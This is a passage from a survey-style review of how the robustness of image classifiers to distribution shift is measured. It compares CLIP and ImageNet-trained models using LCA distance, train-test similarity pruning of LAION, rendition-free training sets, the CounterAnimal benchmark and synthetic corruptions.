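The measure relies on a class hierarchy, a tree that groups classes into broader and broader categories. Shi, Gare and colleagues use WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, on which ImageNet's classes are based. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the narrowest category that contains both. If y is the correct class, y′ the predicted class and N their lowest common ancestor, the LCA distance is

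D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(N), with f(node) = −log₂ p(node).

Here p(node) is the share of all classes that lie under the node. In a tree with K classes, of which n lie under N, f(y) is log₂ K and f(N) is log₂ K − log₂ n. The distance therefore simplifies to log₂ n, so a mistake is more severe when the narrowest category that includes both classes contains more classes.

Suppose a tree has eight classes, of which two are mammals (cat and dog), two are birds and four are vehicles, including car. One model labels a picture of a cat "dog". The smallest category containing both classes is mammals, which has two classes, so the distance is log₂ 2 = 1. Another model labels the same picture "car". Only the whole tree contains both cat and car, so the distance is log₂ 8 = 3. Both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

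The distance also depends on the shape of the tree, as *Hier-COS* (2025) points out for averaged LCA distances in general. If the invented tree had four breeds of dog instead of one dog class, confusing a cat with a dog would give a distance of log₂ 5 = 2.3 instead of 1.

A model's score is its average distance over the pictures it gets wrong. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) had already averaged over mistakes, using the height of the common ancestor in the tree as the distance.

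### Results for 75 models

Shi, Gare and colleagues downloaded 36 vision models trained on ImageNet's labels, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and 39 image-text models, most of them versions of CLIP. The 39 image-text models are not all independent, because five pairs trained on LAION-400M seem to differ only in whether training stopped after 31 or 32 passes through the data, and OpenAI's ResNet-50 seems to appear three times under different names.

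For each shifted test set, the table gives the R² of a straight line that predicts accuracy on that set from either accuracy or LCA distance on ImageNet. The lines use no logit or probit transform, so these values are not directly comparable with those for the two-reference baseline.

| Shifted test set | Accuracy, all models | LCA distance, all models | Accuracy, vision models | LCA distance, vision models | Accuracy, image-text models | LCA distance, image-text models |
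|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

Within each family, ImageNet LCA distance predicts shifted accuracy about as well as ImageNet accuracy does, because the two measures are closely correlated, with an R² of 0.97 for vision models and 0.94 for image-text models. Across all 75 models, the R² between them is only 0.17. The advantage of LCA distance therefore comes almost entirely from where it places the two families relative to each other. That placement is the same for every shifted set and works on four of them, so it does more than fit the gap between the families on a single set.

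ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 much better than LCA distance does. Shi, Gare and colleagues suggest that patterns peculiar to ImageNet carry over to ImageNet-V2, which is a near-copy. Such patterns would raise the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models on both sets without making their mistakes milder, so ImageNet accuracy would reflect the advantage but LCA distance would not. If they are right, training on ImageNet also inflates the accuracy on which the usual baseline is based, which supports the objection to using ImageNet as the reference set.

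### Hierarchies built by clustering

WordNet might happen to suit these models, so Shi, Gare and colleagues repeated the analysis with hierarchies made from image features. For each of the 75 models, they averaged the model's features for each ImageNet class and used k-means to group the 1,000 averages into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 clusters. Classes that share a cluster at a finer level count as closer. They then computed every model's LCA score under each of the 75 resulting hierarchies.

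The next table gives correlations with shifted accuracy across all 75 models, without their signs.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance, WordNet | LCA distance, clustered hierarchies: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.980 | 0.582 | 0.815 (0.721–0.863) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.275 | 0.903 | 0.773 (0.715–0.829) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.140 | 0.883 | 0.712 (0.646–0.780) |
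| ImageNet-A | 0.094 | 0.839 | 0.662 (0.577–0.717) |
| ObjectNet | 0.522 | 0.956 | 0.930 (0.890–0.952) |

The choice of source model makes little difference. On the four more distant sets, all 75 clustered hierarchies beat accuracy but do worse than WordNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, their average correlation of 0.773 corresponds to an R² of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for WordNet. On ImageNet-V2, all 75 do better than WordNet. A hierarchy based on visual features thus gives results somewhat closer to those of plain accuracy, and part of WordNet's success depends on its arrangement of classes by meaning. The clustered hierarchies may also simply be cruder, since each level is clustered separately and the levels need not form a proper tree.

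### What a single line implies

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, so it depends on the metric used to make the prediction as well as on the reference set. If image-text and ImageNet models fall on the same line when LCA distance is the predictor, image-text models have little or no effective robustness by that measure, even though ImageNet is still the only reference set. Their large apparent gains on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet would then be specific to predictions based on ImageNet accuracy.

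Unlike the two-reference baseline, LCA distance requires no access to the training data, so Shi, Gare and colleagues could include OpenAI's CLIP models.

However, the single line depends on averaging over mistakes instead of all images. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) warns that this average can improve when a model makes additional mild mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes at distance 1 and 100 at distance 3, for an average of 2. If it makes 200 more mistakes at distance 1, its average improves to 1.5 even though it has become less accurate.

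Four models for which Shi, Gare and colleagues give full results show how much this matters. The average distance over all images, counting correct answers as zero, is the average distance per mistake multiplied by the error rate.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance per mistake | LCA distance per image | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 6.64 | 2.01 | 27.2% |
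| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 6.54 | 1.75 | 31.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | 2.66 | 39.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 64.1% | 6.17 | 2.21 | 50.4% |

When distances are averaged over mistakes only, the CLIP models have lower distances and higher ObjectNet accuracy than the ImageNet models, which is consistent with the single line. If the average covers all images, the CLIP models have higher distances than both ImageNet models, and the two families separate again. *Hier-COS* notes that averaging over all images has the opposite bias, towards models with high accuracy, so it is not a neutral alternative.

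CLIP's lower score per mistake could partly reflect additional mild mistakes. If CLIP ResNet-50 made as many mistakes as ResNet-50, with the same average severity, plus some extra ones, the extra mistakes would need to average 5.96 to bring its score down to 6.33. This explanation is weaker for the larger CLIP model. Compared with ResNet-18, its extra mistakes would have to average 3.6, far milder than the average for any model in the table.

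### Whether milder mistakes explain generalisation

Shi, Gare and colleagues propose that LCA distance reveals which features a model relies on. Ostriches share long legs and necks with cranes and flamingos, their neighbours in the hierarchy. In photographs, ostriches also share a grassy background with lions. A model that relies on body shape will tend to confuse an ostrich with another bird, and it should still recognise an ostrich in a drawing without grass. A model that relies on grass will confuse ostriches with more distant classes, such as lions, and fail on the drawing.

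They illustrate this with simulated data in which two pairs of similar classes differ on two features. The first feature follows the hierarchy. The second ignores it but separates the four classes better, and is missing from the shifted data. A classifier that uses the first feature has an error of 33% on familiar data and 32% on shifted data, with an average LCA distance of 1.0. A classifier that uses the second has an error of 14% on familiar data, with a distance of 2.0, but its error on shifted data is 75%, the rate expected from guessing. If the first feature had been removed instead, the classifier with the lower LCA distance would have been the one guessing. The simulation shows how LCA distance could predict generalisation, but real shifts may also remove features that follow WordNet.

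Shi, Gare and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is a correlation. They point out that a model built to always choose the wrong class nearest to the correct one would have a low LCA distance and zero accuracy.

One of their experiments comes closer to a causal test. They trained new final layers on the features of six vision models, using a loss that penalises distant mistakes more than near ones, and averaged the weights with those of an ordinary final layer. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, while ImageNet-R accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for five of the models and by 6 points for ResNet-50. Training with the hierarchy can therefore help, but the gains are small compared with the difference between the families. In the main comparison, CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 56.2% on ImageNet-R and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 36.1%.

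A simpler explanation for the difference in LCA distance is how image-text models classify. A zero-shot CLIP model compares an image with the vectors of class names, and related names are likely to have similar vectors. When the model is wrong, it may choose a related name for that reason alone. Ordinary training on ImageNet labels treats all wrong classes as equally wrong. WordNet also arranges classes by meaning, so classifying by name could lower a CLIP model's LCA distance without making its image features more robust. LCA distance would then partly indicate which family a model belongs to.

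The wording of the class names affects a CLIP model's predictions even when the image encoder stays the same. When Shi, Gare and colleagues added each class's broader categories to the text input, stating for example that a dalmatian is a type of dog, which is a type of animal, ImageNet accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.6%. Listing the same categories without saying how they are related lowered it to 38.1%.

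The CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet's own pictures and Flickr text could help separate the two explanations. These models classify by name but have roughly the same accuracy trend as ordinary ImageNet models. If their mistakes were as mild as those of web-trained CLIP models, the LCA line would overestimate their accuracy under shift, and classification by name would be the better explanation. If their mistakes were as severe as those of ordinary ImageNet models, that would count against classification by name.

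### Predictors that differ between groups of models

*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a predictor of robustness has to be chosen separately for each kind of model. Its predictors are computed from a model's weights alone. Most describe the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which each matrix stretches its input in different directions.

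They sorted 116 models for images, text, sound, proteins and other data into 15 groups by architecture and pretraining, and selected one statistic for each group. The outcome was the loss of accuracy under one shift. To test how consistently a statistic ranks the models in a group, they left out one model at a time, computed the rank correlation among the rest, and took the median.

The absolute value of this leave-one-out correlation averages 0.824 over the 15 groups. It falls to 0.745 when models are grouped by architecture alone, to 0.478 when they are grouped by pretraining method alone, and to 0.245 when one statistic is used for all 116 models. The sign of the correlation can also differ between groups. A higher average stable rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, correlates with a larger loss of accuracy in BERT-type text models (+0.808)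 but a smaller loss in similar protein models (−0.891).

The five vision groups give much weaker support for separate predictors. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with higher values lose more accuracy.

| Vision group | Models | Selected statistic | Correlation, selected statistic | Correlation, number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and SigLIP transformers | 6 | Noise-like share of the spectrum | +0.750 | −0.865 |
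| DINO transformers | 5 | Noise-like share of the spectrum | +0.800 | −0.745 |
| Supervised transformers | 7 | Noise-like share of the spectrum | +0.714 | −0.950 |
| Swin transformers | 8 | Noise-like share of the spectrum | +0.893 | −0.750 |
| Convolutional networks | 7 | Variation in stable rank between layers | −0.829 | −0.918 |

Four of the five groups share a statistic and a direction, although according to an appendix to the study, CLIP, DINO and supervised transformers need different ones. Model size alone correlates slightly more strongly, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.80, and its correlation has the same direction in every vision group.

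The leave-one-out procedure also does not test the choice of statistic, because Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic and direction using the same accuracy losses. With five models, a random ranking has a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other about 13% of the time. Among ten independent statistics, at least one would reach that level about three times in four. The real candidates overlap, so the true figure is lower. Bae and colleagues also excluded several text, protein and genomic models because they broke their group's pattern.

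They did record predictions for three new families before testing them, and each result went in the predicted direction. But none of these families contained vision models, and two of the tests compared only two models each.

The vision results also concern a different kind of robustness. The models are tested only under heavy synthetic noise, not natural shifts. The CLIP models classify through a final layer trained on ImageNet instead of by class name, and the outcome is the raw drop in accuracy rather than effective robustness.

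The correlation over all 116 models is low, but it combines accuracy losses on unrelated tasks, so it isn't a counterexample to the LCA line. The reversals between text and protein models are still a reason to check the LCA line in smaller groups. Shi, Gare and colleagues report results for only two model families, but CLIP models trained on LAION, YFCC-15M and OpenAI's data follow different accuracy trends on several test sets. If LCA distance can replace accuracy as a common predictor, it should put those groups on one line too.

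## Whether the shifted test sets are equally unfamiliar to the models compared

The two-reference baseline and LCA distance both change how researchers predict OOD accuracy, but researchers still measure it on the shifted test set. Comparing models by this accuracy is fair only if the shifted images are about equally unfamiliar to all of them.

The makers of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch collected images that look unlike ImageNet's photographs. They could not have made them unlike LAION-400M, which did not exist yet, and a crawl of the web picks up plenty of drawings, logos and paintings. If a CLIP model has trained on millions of such pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is partly ID accuracy, even though the plot treats it as OOD accuracy. (A reference set made from LAION may contain the same styles, which is a separate problem for the horizontal axis.)

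### Near-copies and nearest neighbours

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar each test image is to the images in LAION-400M and in ImageNet's training set. They turned every image into a vector with a CLIP image encoder and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They counted a training image as a near-copy of a test image if their vectors were less than 0.05 apart.

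By this measure, 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-copy in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. The imbalance is reversed for ImageNet's own validation images, of which 0.14% have a near-copy in LAION-400M and 2.67% have one in ImageNet's training set.

| Test set | Near-copy in LAION-400M | Near-copy in ImageNet's training set | Closest image is in LAION-400M |
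|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.14% | 2.67% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24% | 0.10% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07% | 0.13% | 47.4% |
| ObjectNet | 0% | 0% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.99% | 0.35% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.05% | 0.04% | 97.9% |

The last column gives the share of test images that have a closer match in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set. LAION-400M's size explains some of these figures. The copy that Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded had 377 million images, almost 300 times as many as ImageNet, so it has far more chances to contain a close match. Even so, ImageNet is closer to most ImageNet-V2 images, which fits the view that this set is barely a shift for ImageNet models. LAION-400M is closer to almost all ImageNet-Sketch images.

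Near-copies are too rare to explain CLIP's large gains. If a LAION model classified every copied sketch correctly but would have misclassified them all without the copies, the copies would add 3.1 percentage points to its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The true effect is probably smaller, because a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified only up to 69% of the copied sketches correctly, and it also classified 35% of the sketches with no similar training image correctly. Even this difference may overstate the benefit of a copy, since clear drawings of common objects are both easier to classify and more likely to appear on several websites.

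### Removing the closest images from LAION

Similar images that are not copies could still matter. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from the training data and trained CLIP again. They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images, because a model trained on it is almost as accurate and takes less time to train. For a given shifted test set, the procedure was as follows:

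1. Add ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions made from their class names.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to that test image than the recorded value.
4. Train a CLIP model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The pruning removes LAION sketches of dogs with similarities of 0.85 and 0.65 but keeps a LAION photograph with 0.55. Once this has been done for every test sketch, the nearest training image is exactly as similar to each sketch as the nearest ImageNet image is. Adding ImageNet in the first step guarantees this match, because the nearest remaining LAION image might be less similar.

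The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for a ViT-B/32 trained on each version of the data. "Pruned for" names the test set whose close matches were removed.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | – | 62.1 | 54.2 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 44.8 | 21.7 |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 23.3 |
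| Pruned for ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.6 | 59.5 | 72.7 | 49.6 | 45.1 | 23.5 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 50.5 | 45.3 | 23.2 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 59.6 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 45.1 | 23.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 22.7 |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 50.1 | 43.7 | 22.7 |
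| Pruned for ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 68.9 | 60.1 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 23.0 |
| Pruned for all six | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 58.6 | 67.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 |

Pruning the training data for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there by 3.4 points. These are real losses, given that pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed only about 4% of the training images. Changes on the other test sets are no larger than one would expect from training the same model twice. ObjectNet accuracy, for instance, ranges from 43.7% to 45.3% across models whose training data hardly differ.

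CLIP kept most of its advantage on ImageNet-Sketch after the training images most similar to that test set were pruned. From the accuracy trend of ImageNet-trained models, Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected a model with 68.3% on ImageNet to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8%, about 31 points more. Without pruning, the difference was about 36 points, so the most similar images account for perhaps a seventh of it. A ResNet-101 with a higher ImageNet accuracy of 77.2% scores only 27.6% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity between training and test images is not the main reason for CLIP's performance and that the size and variety of its data probably matter more.

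The CLIP models in this experiment trained on ImageNet's own images, so ImageNet is no longer a wholly unfamiliar reference set for them. Adding those images raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet, 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Effective robustness therefore fell, as one would expect if part of the original gain came from a mismatched reference set, but it remained very large on ImageNet-Sketch. However, ImageNet made up only about 0.6% of the combined training data, so the reference set still matches only a small part of what the models trained on.

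One weakness is that similarity between images was measured with a CLIP model. If that measure misses some kinds of resemblance, images that match the test sets in those ways stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared the model's similarity scores between test images and ImageNet with those from a larger CLIP model and found rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which CLIP model is used, but both models may miss the same kinds of resemblance.

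### Removing a whole style

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch leaves many drawings in LAION. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, removed images by style instead. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that preserve fine texture, such as photographs and realistic computer graphics, counted as natural. Images with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, cartoons and most paintings, counted as renditions. Collages and other mixtures counted as ambiguous.

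They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and applied them to LAION-200M. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted validation images were classified correctly. This strict threshold left most of LAION-200M unsorted but produced two fairly clean collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

By this count, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With a less strict threshold, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%. According to the classifiers, renditions also made up at least 6.4% of the data left after pruning for all six test sets in the earlier experiment, or about 12 million images. The pruning had therefore missed roughly three-quarters of the renditions that the strict classifier could identify.

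The follow-up compared CLIP models trained on sets of 57 million images each. Two of the sets were versions of LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million images replaced by renditions, and another was a random sample of LAION-200M. The natural test sets are ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet. The rendition test sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles. The cleaned versions leave out test images that the classifiers could not confidently assign to the intended style.

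| Training data, 57 million images | Natural, original | Rendition, original | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| With 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When models are trained without renditions, their accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets falls by more than half, while their accuracy on natural images hardly changes. This loss specific to renditions is similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs does not seem to make up for missing renditions, at least in that range.

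Cleaning the test sets also mattered. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they examined, the researchers labelled 22 as natural and 119 as ambiguous. Photographs in a test set of renditions help a model trained only on photographs, and removing them lowered the LAION-Natural model's accuracy by 4 points.

With ImageNet as the reference, effective robustness varied with the mix of training images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the ImageNet models' line than the models trained on renditions or on a mixture were. So CLIP's apparent gains are largest on the two test sets where the gain depends most on having seen the style in training.

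The choice of subset made little difference on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Pruning close matches for ObjectNet had also made almost no difference, so neither experiment explains the gain on ObjectNet. That gain could come from the mismatched reference set, or from web photographs of objects at odd angles and in odd places, which nobody removed in these studies.

LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may also differ in the objects they show, because the researchers did not balance the classes. Some objects are drawn more often than they are photographed, so a model trained on LAION-Natural would have fewer examples of them. This is unlikely to explain a loss of more than half, because accuracy on natural images was similar. A few misclassified renditions probably remain in LAION-Natural, and removing them might have made the loss even larger.

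A model trained on LAION-Natural is also close to the held-out model needed to test whether effective robustness measured against the two-reference plane misses a benefit of training on drawings. The follow-up measured effective robustness only against ImageNet, so this test has not yet been done.

### Why the two removals give different answers

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP stays far above the ImageNet line when trained without the images most similar to the test images. The follow-up found that most of CLIP's advantage on renditions disappears when the training data contains no images in that style. Both results can be right, because a model can learn how drawings represent things from drawings that don't resemble any particular test image.

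A model can learn from a sketch of a cat that outlines can stand for edges and that fur may be missing. If it has also seen photographs of dogs, this may be enough for it to recognise a sketch of a dog. Pruning the training set removes the sketches of dogs closest to a test sketch of a dog, but it removes sketches of cats, chairs and ships only if they are close to some other test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility but did not settle whether CLIP combines style and content in this way.

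The pruning procedure also equalises only the distance to the single nearest training image, not the number of images almost as near. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the permitted maximum, while ImageNet had 131,000. A model trained on the pruned LAION data therefore had nearly 70 times as many fairly similar images to learn from as one trained on ImageNet.

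Diminishing returns probably add to the difference. In the follow-up's mixing experiments, adding a relatively small number of renditions raised accuracy on rendition test sets much more than adding a far larger number of photographs did. If the first few million renditions provide most of the benefit, going from 16 million to 12 million will lower accuracy on these test sets only slightly, while removing nearly all of them will lower it a lot.

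An earlier experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues fits this account. When they removed the 50, 100 or 150 million LAION-200M images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on that set fell much faster than when they removed images at random. To check whether they had simply removed the best images, they tested the same models on two sets of digit images, where removing those similar images helped in several cases. The loss was therefore specific to test sets like ImageNet.

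Whether a model has seen the style matters more for effective robustness, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to test a shift in style. A model trained on ImageNet has to generalize from photographs to drawings, while one trained on LAION has already seen drawings and only has to generalize to new ones. The LAION model's higher accuracy on drawings is real and useful, but it is weak evidence that the model handles unseen styles better.

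### Removing overlapping test images

Since outsiders cannot prune OpenAI's unreleased training data, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, removed images from the test sets. They used the 100 million Flickr items of YFCC100M as a stand-in for OpenAI's data. They measured similarity with one of CLIP's image encoders, dropped test images that were too similar to an image in YFCC100M, and recalculated CLIP's accuracy on the rest.

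CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set of ImageNet pictures with the textures of paintings. Wang, Jia and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness to natural shifts may be due at least partly to overlap between the test sets and its training data. Overlap is plausible for ImageNet-V2, since its photographs also come from Flickr.

But the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because images unlike anything in a huge photo collection are likely to be unusual, and unusual images are harder for any model. If ImageNet models lost as much accuracy on the reduced ImageNet-V2, the cause would be the difficulty of the remaining images, not CLIP's training data. Retraining avoids this problem because the test images stay the same. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION for ImageNet-V2 and retrained, accuracy on that set did not fall.

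ImageNet-V2 is also the test set with the smallest advantage for overlap to explain. Wang, Jia and colleagues paired four CLIP models with ImageNet models, and ImageNet-V2 is the only one of the seven natural shifts on which all four had lower raw accuracy than the ImageNet model they were paired with. The apparent gain of LAION models in effective robustness is also much smaller on ImageNet-V2 than on renditions. Whether overlap explains the large gains on renditions needs a separate test, such as the one in the follow-up study.

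### A test set selected on CLIP's failures

Researchers can build a shift around CLIP's weaknesses, just as they may have built the standard shifts around ImageNet's. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* with CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They downloaded recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand.

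Then they ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The animal's easy group was the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and its hard group was those with the background on which the model was least accurate. The model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass.

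Over all 45 animals, the same model scores 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30 points. For other CLIP models the drop ranges from 9 to 24 points. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested 15 models trained on ImageNet and found drops of 8 to 20 points. They concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the patterns in CounterAnimal. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, as did those trained on the more strictly filtered DataComp and DFN collections, but more data without better filtering did not reliably reduce the drop.

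Raw accuracy drops exaggerate the contrast because a less accurate model is expected to lose more, as on other shifted sets. The next table therefore pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that have nearly the same accuracy on the easy groups.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 76.0% | 53.7% | VGG-13 | 75.3% | 58.4% |
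| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In these pairs, the ImageNet model scores 2 to 5 points higher on the hard groups. That agrees with the direction Wang, Lin and colleagues report, but the difference is small compared with CLIP's gains on ImageNet-R.

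The way the photographs were selected could produce some of it. The model used to choose the groups does far worse than the rest. It scores 37% on the hard groups, whereas an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the easy groups would score about 48%, judging by the two nearest ImageNet models, AlexNet and VGG-11.

Chance alone can create such a gap. Suppose an animal appears on five backgrounds, with 100 photographs on each, and a model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. Its measured accuracy on each background will vary by about 5 points, and the best and worst backgrounds will differ by about 11 points on average. The animal would usually pass the 5-point rule even though the background has no effect. Other CLIP models learned from similar data and tend to fail on the same photographs, so they will show part of the same gap. ImageNet models make different mistakes, so they will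 show less of it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the CLIP models were more robust on the resulting set. They take this to confirm that the two kinds of training data contain different accidental patterns, and that their method finds the patterns of whichever model is used to select the images. But it also means that neither set is a fair basis for ranking the two kinds of model, because the family whose member selects the images does worse. Similarly, in Shi, Carlini and colleagues' plots, the family whose training data matched the reference set looked less robust. ImageNet-A has the same bias in CLIP's favour because its images were selected on an ImageNet model's mistakes.

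The background also probably does not cause the whole drop, because the animal's appearance changes with it. The easy vultures are in the sky and the hard ones are in trees, so the easy birds are mostly flying and the hard ones are perched. Flamingos show the reverse, with the easy ones in water and the hard ones in the sky. Arctic foxes are easy on snow and hard on grass, but their coats are also white in winter and brown in summer. Pasting the same animal onto different backgrounds would isolate the effect of the background, but it would make the shift synthetic.

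A separate experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues does control the background. They put objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, matching each class with one colour in 80% of its pictures. Then they fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on these pictures and tested them on pictures where the usual pairing no longer held.

| Training of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | Usual colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
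| No fine-tuning | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| CLIP objective, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| CLIP objective, captions name object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary training on class labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model lost only 2 points, because it had not learned to associate these colours with these objects. After fine-tuning, it relied on them heavily, whichever objective it was trained with. Captions that named only the object did better than class labels here, but worse with a ResNet-50 (0.8% compared with 5.3%). Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training with its objective will pick up a background feature that is prominent and strongly tied to the class. These results support Radford and colleagues' view that part of the zero-shot gain comes from never having trained on ImageNet. They also imply that CLIP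 will rely on coincidental correlations in its own training data, which a test set designed around ImageNet will seldom reveal.

### Artificial changes to the images

Researchers can avoid selecting test images based on any model's mistakes by altering images in ways that are unlikely to appear in either training set. Wang, Jia and colleagues found no sign of CLIP's usual advantage on the synthetic shifts in their benchmark. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 17.2% on Stylized ImageNet and 40.3% on ImageNet-C, a set of images corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions. The same architecture trained on ImageNet scores 30.6% and 50.8%. Some of the difference is due to CLIP's lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, 63.4% compared with 78.7%.

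They suspect that CLIP gains nothing here because its training data lack such images. That would fit the results on renditions, but these test sets also favour ImageNet models in one respect, because they consist of altered pictures from ImageNet, the collection those models were trained on.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 fell from 59.9% to 22.6%, while that of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell only from 76.1% to 68.7%. CLIP has learned to connect written words with objects, so the wrong name misleads it. An ImageNet classifier hasn't learned this, so the text does little more than clutter the picture. An alteration that is new to both training sets can therefore still be much harder for one model than for the other.

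LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark designed for web-trained models, uses six artificial distortions that should be new to them. This addresses the problem of familiar test images more directly than using corruptions such as blur, which are common on the web. However, success on synthetic shifts like these is a poor guide to success on natural ones, so a web-trained model could do badly on LAION-C and still be robust to natural shifts, or the reverse.

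## Baselines that account for pretraining when models are fine-tuned

Teams often pretrain a model on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for the task at hand. If the smaller dataset is ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is again ID accuracy, and the mismatch that inflates the effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP models largely disappears.

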